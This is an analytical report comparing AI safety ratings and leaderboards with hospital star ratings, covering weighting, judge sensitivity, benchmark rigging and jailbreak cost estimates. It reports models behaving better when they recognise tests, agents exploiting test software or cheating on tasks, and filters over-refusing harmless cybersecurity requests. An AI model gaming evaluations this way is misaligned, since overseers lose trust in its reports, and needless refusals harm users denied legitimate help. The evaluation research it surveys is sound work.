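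Twenty of them said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. Twelve said they could tell a missing result from a poor one, and twelve agreed that the site makes clear that one overall score isn't enough to call an organisation "safe".

The researchers used a convenience sample and didn't test participants' understanding. Actual understanding could well be lower than reported, because people may think they understand a score when they don't. Fewer than half of the participants felt sure of the index's limits, which is discouraging because the index is unusually open about its methods.

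### Whether a safety rating should count capability

The site also has a slider that lets visitors lower the scores of more capable models. If *s* is a model's safety score and *c* is its capability, both out of 100, the formula is:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The visitor sets *w* between 0, where only safety counts, and 1, where only capability counts. The capability figure comes from a general intelligence index published by Artificial Analysis.

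At *w* = 0.5, the score is the square root of *s* × (100 − *c*). A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 gets √(80 × 40), or 56.6. One with a safety score of 60 and a capability of 20 gets √(60 × 80), or 69.3. The model that behaves worse therefore ranks higher. The order reverses when *w* falls below about 0.29.

Better safeguards couldn't close the gap, because even with a perfect safety score of 100, the first model would get an overall score of only √(100 × 40), or 63.2. Its developer could raise the overall score further only by making the model less capable.

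Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, also combines safety and capability in the Risk Index on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers 15 developers and four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that the highest Risk Index recorded so far had risen over the past year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological weapons, 17% for chemical weapons and 50% for loss of control.

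The same report found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. A combined index can therefore rise even if models refuse harmful requests as often as before. Someone who saw only the Risk Index might wrongly conclude that developers had weakened their safeguards.

A regulator concerned with total harm has good reason to count a model's capability as well as how often it agrees to help. A weak model that agrees to help with a weapon may give useless instructions, while a strong model that agrees only once in a hundred times may give instructions that work.

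A buyer usually wants to know which of the models capable enough for its needs behaves best. A company that needs a model to write complex software, for example, has already ruled out the weak ones. The Systemic Risk Index's penalty for capability makes the remaining models harder to compare on behavior. General capability is also a poor substitute for dangerous capability, since under the index's formula a model would lose points just for getting better at translation.

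It seems better to publish the two scores separately. Concordia AI uses them without choosing a weight, by listing the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. If the two models in the example were the only ones available, both would be listed, because one is more capable and the other is less safe. A regulator could examine the listed models first.

### Rewarding refusal

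A chatbot that refused every request would be useless, but it would break none of AILuminate's rules and would earn an "Excellent" if the judges made no mistakes. The Systemic Risk Index has the same weakness. Its website shows how often models answer legitimate security questions, but this result doesn't count towards the grades.

On that test, Mistral scored 98.8 and Anthropic 54.6. The nine companies rank in almost exactly the reverse of their order in the overall index. Some of the difference in safety between companies may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse, rather than from skill at recognising harmful requests.

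Artificial Analysis's Safety Index also counts answers to harmless requests, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything, but the index gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests. If those refusals counted for 70% of the score, for example, a model that refused everything would score 70, while one that responded correctly to 90% of each kind of request would score 90.

The firm left out bias, manipulation and privacy because the right response there depends on judgement or context. This makes its scores easier to defend but narrower. The firm also tests open-weight models without safety filters, as a determined attacker would use them. Mistral's results on AILuminate suggest that testing without filters could change a grade.

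### Changing the judge's instructions

Small changes to an AI judge's written instructions can alter the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm.

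The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the responses were the same each time. GPT-4.1's share ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from minor rewording of the judge's instructions. For instance, the judge tended to be stricter when its instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", though these instructions differed in other words too.

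Much of the instability came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. The share of harmful responses to them varied by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in each of the other six categories. People also disagree about when a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so better instructions might not settle the question.

The rankings were steadier than the scores. Zhang compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The mean was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so two sets of instructions disagreed on the order of just under one pair on average. In a second analysis that also used different judge models, the mean fell to 0.74, which corresponds to disagreement on about two pairs.

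Most of the differences were among models in the middle of the ranking. Zhang repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the requests, and in 84% of them, whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked as safer depended on the set of instructions. DeepSeek V3 came last under all 12 sets. First place was less certain than Zhang suggests, because the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 also changed in 52% of the resamples.

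Zhang's figures also provide a test of the idea behind AILuminate's relative grades, if we treat GLM-5 as the reference system. DeepSeek V3's score nearly triples between the most lenient and the strictest instructions, but its ratio to GLM-5's score varies only from 1.3 to 1.9. A relative scale therefore removes much of the effect of the judge's strictness, but not all of it. DeepSeek V3 would still get a "Fair" under ten sets of instructions and a "Good" under two.

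The study has no human verdicts, so it can't show which instructions are most accurate. Zhang suggests that benchmark developers could publish their exact instructions and the range of results under several wordings. Publishing AILuminate's instructions would conflict with keeping its judging method secret, but MLCommons could publish the range without revealing the instructions.

### Changing the weights

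A leaderboard's winner may also depend on the weights. Sha and Zhao (*BenchScope*, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six capability tests. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and recalculated the ranking with each. A model other than the original winner came first in 38% of the trials, and 23 models came first at least once.

The result depends on how much the weights can vary. The top model changed in 12% of trials when the weights stayed close to equal, and in 63% when they were extreme. The model that usually ranked first was 441st in mathematics, so it would have been a bad choice for a buyer who needed a model for mathematics.

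First place among thousands of models is especially fragile because many of them have similar scores. When Sha and Zhao removed one test, the top model dropped to fourth, even though the old and new rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.95. Changes to Medicare's method had a similar effect on hospital stars.

The six tests also overlapped. Sha and Zhao broke the differences between models into separate patterns to estimate how many independent signals the tests provide. The estimate is 1 ÷ Σ*λ*², where *λ* is the share of the differences that each pattern explains. Six equally important patterns would give 6. The leaderboard's figure is 1.7, which is what one pattern explaining 76% of the differences and five explaining about 5% each would give. Two of the tests had a correlation of 0.96, so averaging them counted nearly the same ability twice.

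Safety tests may overlap less. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK's AI Security Institute, applied latent variable models to the results of 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between the AI models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A model could do well on one factor and badly on another, so an overall safety grade, like most hospital ratings, needs weights that someone can justify.

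Changing the weights of the four risks in the Systemic Risk Index could change some companies' ranks, but not first or last place, because Anthropic has the highest published score on every risk and Mistral the lowest. xAI leads Z.ai by only 0.3 points overall. Raising the weight of loss of control from 25% to 30%, and reducing the others equally, would put Z.ai ahead.

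## Which lessons carry over from hospitals to AI models

Because of health ratings, managers have lost their jobs, patients have moved between nursing homes, and insurers have received billions of dollars. AI ratings have mostly brought publicity so far. The first table compares how the main schemes work.

| Scheme | What it rates | Source of weights | Source of data | Cut points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
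| Medicare hospital stars, 2016–2020 | Hospitals | Medicare for groups, a statistical model within them | Results that Medicare publishes | Clustering |
| Medicare hospital stars since 2021 | Hospitals | Medicare | Results that Medicare publishes | Clustering within peer groups, with a safety cap from 2026 |
| Leapfrog grades | Hospital safety | Published formula | Medicare and a voluntary survey | Fixed scores |
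| English stars, 2001–2005 | NHS trusts | Government, with most weight on key targets | Mostly trusts' own figures | Mainly results on key targets |
| Nursing home stars | Nursing homes | Medicare's rules for adding and removing stars | Inspections, payrolls and homes' own reports | Fixed shares in each state for inspections |
| Medicare Advantage stars | Insurers' contracts | Medicare | Insurers' records, surveys and test calls | Reset every year, with a bonus at four stars |
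| AI Safety Index | AI companies | Equal for six domains, reviewers' judgement within them | Company documents, a survey, tests and news | Fixed grade scale |
| AILuminate | AI systems | All prompts pooled | Responses to hidden prompts | Mostly relative to a reference system |
| Systemic Risk Index | AI models | Equal for four risks | Responses to altered public tests | Fixed bands |

The second table compares the effects of the ratings.

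| Scheme | Consequences | Known or suspected gaming | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare hospital stars | Publicity | None established | Hospital managers, with little evidence about patients |
| Leapfrog grades | Publicity and advertising | Possibly skipping the survey to avoid a low grade | Insurers that buy the data, some patients |
| English stars | Managers' jobs, trusts' freedom | Altered ambulance times and waiting lists | Ministers and managers |
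| Nursing home stars | More or fewer admissions | Suspected inflation of self-reported figures | Some patients, probably discharge planners |
| Medicare Advantage stars | At least $13.4 billion in bonuses in 2026 | Merging contracts | Medicare and insurers |
| AI Safety Index | Publicity | None established | AI companies, according to its publisher |
| AILuminate | Publicity | None established | Unclear |
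| Systemic Risk Index | Publicity | None established | Unclear beyond a survey of 21 people |

The health-care studies didn't cover AI, so applying their lessons to AI models is an argument by analogy, except where a named source supports the same conclusion with evidence about AI.

### Public weights and secret questions

The instability of Medicare's early hospital star ratings is the best argument for setting weights in advance instead of estimating them from results. The argument is even stronger for an index of nine AI companies, which has far too few results to estimate weights from.

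But developers can also use published weights to see which tests are most worth gaming. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to train a model on to get it to the top of a leaderboard. They treat the leaderboard as an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates, so training a model on a test is like bribing one voter to rank it higher. They assume that training on one test doesn't affect the model's results on other tests or its competitors' results.

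They applied the method to two sets of ability tests. The first had 24 tasks and 4,507 models. If the leaderboard used average scores, the median model would need training on 13 tasks (54%) to come first. If it used the mean win rate, the model would need training on 22 tasks (92%). A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it beats, averaged over the tasks. On the second set, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the median model would need training on 28% of subjects under average scores and 78% under the mean win rate.

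Averages are easier to rig than win rates. Suppose a model scores 70 on each of ten tests and beats half of its many competitors on each, for a win rate of 50%. The leader averages 80 and has a win rate of 92%. Training the model to a perfect score on one test adds three points to its average, so it can overtake the leader's average by doing this on four tests. The same training adds only five points to its win rate, so overtaking the leader's win rate would take nine tests.

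Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, so no known method can always do it quickly. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case result and that a developer may easily find a good strategy in practice.

A model's win rate falls when better competitors arrive, even if its behaviour hasn't changed, and it doesn't show by how much the model beat the others. A regulator needs to know how often a model gives dangerous help, so an average of fixed scores may still be the better safety rating, even though it is easier to rig.

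The study covers ability rather than safety, and it counts tests rather than the cost of training. Training on safety tests is also harder to condemn, because a model that learns to refuse a dangerous request has improved, unless it refuses only the wording it was trained on.

A rater can publish how it weights its tests while keeping the questions secret. Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models, publishes the method behind each result in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, but keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. This partly solves the problem that Bevan and Hood found with secret targets for English hospitals, because a developer can learn that its model is weak on biological misuse without seeing the questions.

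### Margins of error

Hospital raters seldom showed how uncertain their ratings were, and AI researchers seldom do either. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Small differences between models mean even less on a saturated benchmark, where the best models all score about the same. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. New benchmarks don't solve the problem for long, since 42.9% of those less than two years old were already saturated.

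AI raters have less excuse than hospital raters for not reporting how much their results could vary. A hospital can't treat the same patients again to see how much luck affected its death rate, but an AI tester can put the same questions to a model many times, reword them or use a different judge to score the answers, and publish the range of results.

### Averages that hide a critical failure

In some AI ratings, good results on one danger can offset bad results on another, as in Medicare's hospital stars. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour into a score from 0 to 100. Lower scores are safer on this index, but higher scores are safer on the Systemic Risk Index, so a reader comparing the two could easily mistake riskier models for safer ones.

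The Systemic Risk Index gives a score for each risk as well as an average, and companies can rank differently on a single risk than they do overall. In the results from Emmerson and colleagues, OpenAI is well ahead of xAI overall, but xAI scores higher on cyber offence, 71.2 to 67.9. The overall score would mislead a buyer worried mainly about cyberattacks.

A cap like Medicare's could help, but it needs reliable measures. If the lowest of the four risk scores set each company's overall grade, harmful manipulation would decide the grade for seven of the nine companies. The index's tests are also weakest for manipulation, because many of the rewritten requests no longer tested the original harm. A cap should therefore apply only to a danger that is critical and well measured. A cap for biological weapons, for example, would make sense once testers agree on how to measure a model's safeguards.

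### Checking what companies report

Auditors found that US nursing homes had failed to report 43% of serious falls, which they could detect only because hospitals kept separate records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading AI developers' safety and security claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

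Raters of AI have one advantage in being able to test a released model themselves instead of relying on its developer's figures. But those tests can't show what happened with a model the developer never released. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and numerical limits.

An auditor with enough access could compare a company's incident reports with its internal logs, as the inspector general compared nursing homes' reports with hospital bills. A rating that relies on companies' own accounts could also mark which facts outsiders have checked.

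### Turning away difficult cases

Most forms of gaming in health care have a plausible counterpart in AI, though the evidence for some of them is much weaker.

| In health care | With AI | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons avoid sicker patients | Models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous | Several tests measure this |
| Hospitals add staff while the government measures waits | Models behave better when they recognise a test | Researchers report it, but its effect on ratings is unclear |
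| Hospitals neglect care that has no target | Developers train models for known tests | Researchers have calculated how many tests it would take |
| Nursing homes leave out falls | Companies leave out incidents | Campaigners allege incomplete disclosure |
| Insurers merge contracts to raise ratings | Developers get a good grade with a filter that some customers don't use | The same model can earn different grades with and without a filter |

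Patient selection is the best studied of these. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined report cards on coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for patients' health, but surgeons can see signs of risk that databases don't record.

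The researchers give two further reasons why providers might avoid very sick patients, even if providers know nothing about the patients beyond what the database records. Weaker surgeons may get nearly the same results as good ones on healthy patients, so they can hide the difference by treating mostly healthy patients. And when a rating covers few operations, one or two unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation.

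To detect selection, Dranove and colleagues compared older Medicare patients who had bypass surgery with those who had heart attacks, from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons can decline most bypass patients, but hospitals can't choose who arrives with a heart attack, so if surgeons were selecting healthier patients, only the bypass group should have become healthier. Compared with other states, the severity of illness among bypass patients fell by 3.7% to 5.3%, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. It didn't fall among heart-attack patients.

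The number of bypass operations among heart-attack patients rose, but all of the increase was among those who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points from a base of 5.5%. Deaths among these sicker patients rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the other showed no clear change.

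The report cards also helped more of the sickest patients get into teaching hospitals, and the researchers used teaching status as a rough sign of quality. But hospital spending rose by about 4%, and the researchers conclude that the report cards left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run. When they used only three nearby states for comparison, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant.

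Other studies had found dramatic improvements in New York, but they counted only patients who had surgery. Suppose a hospital operates on 800 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 200 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. Its death rate is 3.6%, or 36 deaths. If it turns away the sicker patients and 15% of them die without surgery, its published rate falls to 2.0%, while total deaths among the 1,000 patients rise to 46. Risk adjustment would remove this advantage only if it captured everything the surgeons knew about the patients' risk.

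A rating that counts only refusals creates a similar incentive for AI developers, which is why Artificial Analysis tests both harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. Scale Labs' *Fortress* also measures how well safeguards prevent harmful answers and how much they block useful ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a test that pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, but marks the test as saturated.

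These tests count the people a model turns away, much as the heart-surgery study counted patients who never had an operation. But only refusing harmless requests resembles patient selection. A surgeon who declines a very sick patient fails someone who may need help, whereas a model should decline a request for help with a weapon.

Developers sometimes block harmless requests for reasons other than gaming a rating. Anthropic says the filters on its model Claude Fable 5 deliberately block many harmless cybersecurity requests because a wider safety margin catches more dangerous ones. Someone defending a company's network still loses a useful answer, and a rating that counts only refusals would reward the wider margin without measuring this loss.

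### Behaving well during a test

English emergency departments performed better while the government was measuring waiting times. Similarly, a model might behave better during a safety test, even if its developer never intended it to. Among the new problems for safety testing, *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) lists models that alter their behaviour when they sense that they are being evaluated.

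Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by the AI evaluator METR in which advanced models exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of completing the task. They caution that these cases don't show how common the behaviour is, and that anyone making a claim about test recognition should state the exact conditions and how many cases researchers examined. Exploiting a test is also a different ability from recognising a safety test.

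A small difference in behaviour could still distort a rating badly. Suppose a model recognises 60% of dangerous test requests as tests. It refuses 99% of those and 90% of the requests it takes for real, so it gives harmful help in 4.6% of the tests. If it never mistakes real use for a test, it gives harmful help in 10% of real cases. The rating would understate the rate of harmful help by more than half.

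A model that recognises it is being tested could change its behaviour without knowing the questions in advance, so keeping them secret wouldn't prevent this. More realistic test scenarios should help, as should checks on how models behave in ordinary use. Bevan and Hood recommended random hospital visits for much the same reason.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Medicare rated 3,203 hospitals in 2026, while the AI Safety Index graded nine companies. A rule that applies to the lowest-scoring quarter would affect about two of those companies, and adding one company to the index could change which two. The case for fixed standards over relative ratings is therefore even stronger for AI companies than for hospitals.

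Hospitals change slowly enough that last year's death rate is still useful, but AI models are replaced sooner. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which the research non-profit FAR.AI published in July 2026, covers GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others. By mid-November, Gray Swan had published results for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. An annual AI rating would often describe a model that customers no longer use, so each new release needs its own tests, with the date shown on the result.

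AI ratings also have no counterpart to a risk-adjusted death rate. Hospital ratings can count patients who died, but tests of models count dangerous responses, most of which lead to no harm because nobody acts on them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. However, testers can give every model the same requests, so they don't need the adjustment that hospital ratings make for differences between patients.

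The worst harms from AI may be too rare to estimate from a test. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar requests would lead to about 3,000 failures. One failure that helped someone build a biological weapon could matter more than all the others, so a low average failure rate offers little reassurance.

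Unlike a hospital, an open-weight model can be copied, and its grade is a poor guide to the safety of a copy whose safeguards someone has removed. For a very capable open-weight model, a regulator may learn more from testing what the model can do without safeguards than from counting its refusals.

The main users of AI ratings are also likely to be different. Businesses and governments can hire specialists to read detailed results, so they need a single grade less than patients do. Their choices also protect fewer people. A patient can avoid a worse hospital by choosing a safer one, but criminals can still use another model against a company that chose a safe one. FAR.AI argues that security therefore depends heavily on the least secure advanced model that attackers can reach. If so, informed buyers can't solve the problem on their own, however good the ratings are.

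### Minimum standards and the cut-point problem

Medicare Advantage shows the danger of attaching a large reward to one cut point, since a tiny improvement that crosses it can be worth millions of dollars. No AI rating in the tables has such a bonus. But a minimum standard is also a cut point, and it could have large consequences if governments bought only models that met it.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests this use for FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a reusable way past the safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than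 $14,000. Less than $300 was enough to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $58 was enough to find one for Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested.

The standard consists of attacks that a model should withstand. It is achievable because other developers already use defences against all of them, and every developer could pass, whereas Medicare penalises the lowest quarter of hospitals. FAR.AI says that failing shows a model lacks known defences, but passing doesn't certify that it is secure. FAR.AI's cost estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

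A large consequence for missing the standard is easier to defend here than in Medicare Advantage, where insurers just above and just below the bonus threshold are almost equally good. A model that fails against a known attack lacks a protection that its competitors have. The four models' results also differed by more than a hundredfold, so a slightly different standard probably wouldn't have changed which ones looked weak.

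Over time, developers would have a strong reason to block the listed attacks and little else, just as English ambulance services focused on the eight-minute target. FAR.AI has held back some attacks, which should weaken that incentive. Publishing the estimated cost beside a pass would also show buyers which models only just met the standard.

### Separate scores and weights that users choose

Gray Swan publishes separate results for each model and hazard. In November it reported a 5.7% chance that a single attempt would get past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against chemical misuse, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which Gemini 4 Neon did in 8% of runs. An average of its chemical and cheating results would be hard to interpret, because it would combine misuse by people with misbehavior by the model itself.

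Even a single hazard score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of at least one success at a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, and about a 95% chance at 5.7%. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only rough illustrations, but they support Ulurmak and Kurban's recommendation that testers fix the number of attempts in advance and report it.

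Ulurmak and Kurban also argue for separate scores on capability, on behaviour under attack and on what companies disclose. They base this partly on an exploratory audit of ten models, which illustrates the idea but doesn't prove that separate scores would help buyers choose better. But in the experiment with mock websites for choosing a doctor, people who saw only detailed scores chose worse than those who saw a summary. A specialist buyer may cope better with detailed scores, but a school choosing a chatbot might still need a short summary with a prominent warning about any serious weakness.

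Letting users set the weights would avoid imposing one view of what matters. The Systemic Risk Index has a slider for how much a model's capability counts, and 15 of 21 people surveyed by Emmerson and colleagues said the site encouraged them to try other settings. But the four risks always have equal weights. Even if users could change those weights, the designers would still choose the tests and how to score them. Barclay and colleagues raised the same objection to personalised hospital ratings. Developers could also advertise whichever weights put their own model first.

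### Severity scales and hazard levels

Another approach is to rate individual weaknesses instead of models. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. Reviewers consider how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

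A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the four scores set a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. This lets reviewers account for a single exceptionally dangerous result that the formula underrates, but a developer could dispute their discretion.

A jailbreak's severity level can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model discover the flaw before other tools could. The same jailbreak now gets a 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. This change in level reflects a real change in risk, unlike most reclassifications of hospitals.

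The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks, modelled on the system used for software flaws. Grades depend on capability gains, scope and ease of use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). Such scales can help companies and governments decide which problem to fix first, but buyers can't use them to identify the safest model, because a model with no reported jailbreaks may have had less testing.

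*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies assign hazard levels to AI models and set the safeguards each level requires. The idea comes from the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

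A hazard level describes how dangerous a model could be, not how well its developer manages the danger. A laboratory that handles deadly viruses can have a high biosafety level and still be run very safely. Keeping the two separate avoids a problem with combined indexes, where a weak, badly behaved model can outrank a capable, careful one. Deciding where each level begins is the hard part. The proposal gives agencies six months to publish the levels, which seems optimistic when experts haven't agreed on how to compare safeguards.

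### The legal position

Laws and bills on advanced AI mostly require tests, disclosure or audits rather than a summary rating. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce those risks. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify which technical tests would provide meaningful evidence. Their index isn't an official rating and doesn't measure legal compliance.

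According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging in the United States on rules that require developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports on a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers of advanced AI. The bill covers one part of the draft Great American AI Act. That draft also includes a voluntary federal programme for testing models and a three-year limit on state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

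None of these accounts mentions a duty to publish stars, a letter grade or an overall score. They are only summaries, so the full text of a law or bill could still contain one. The proposed hazard levels come closest to an official rating, but they would determine the safeguards a developer needs rather than help customers choose a model.

Some organisations that publish ratings have called for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They did so in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders from ARI (2026) and other groups, including the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and Consumer Reports, which has rated hospitals. The letter doesn't ask Congress for a summary rating, but a government could give a private rating official force without a new rating law by making a minimum grade a condition of its contracts.
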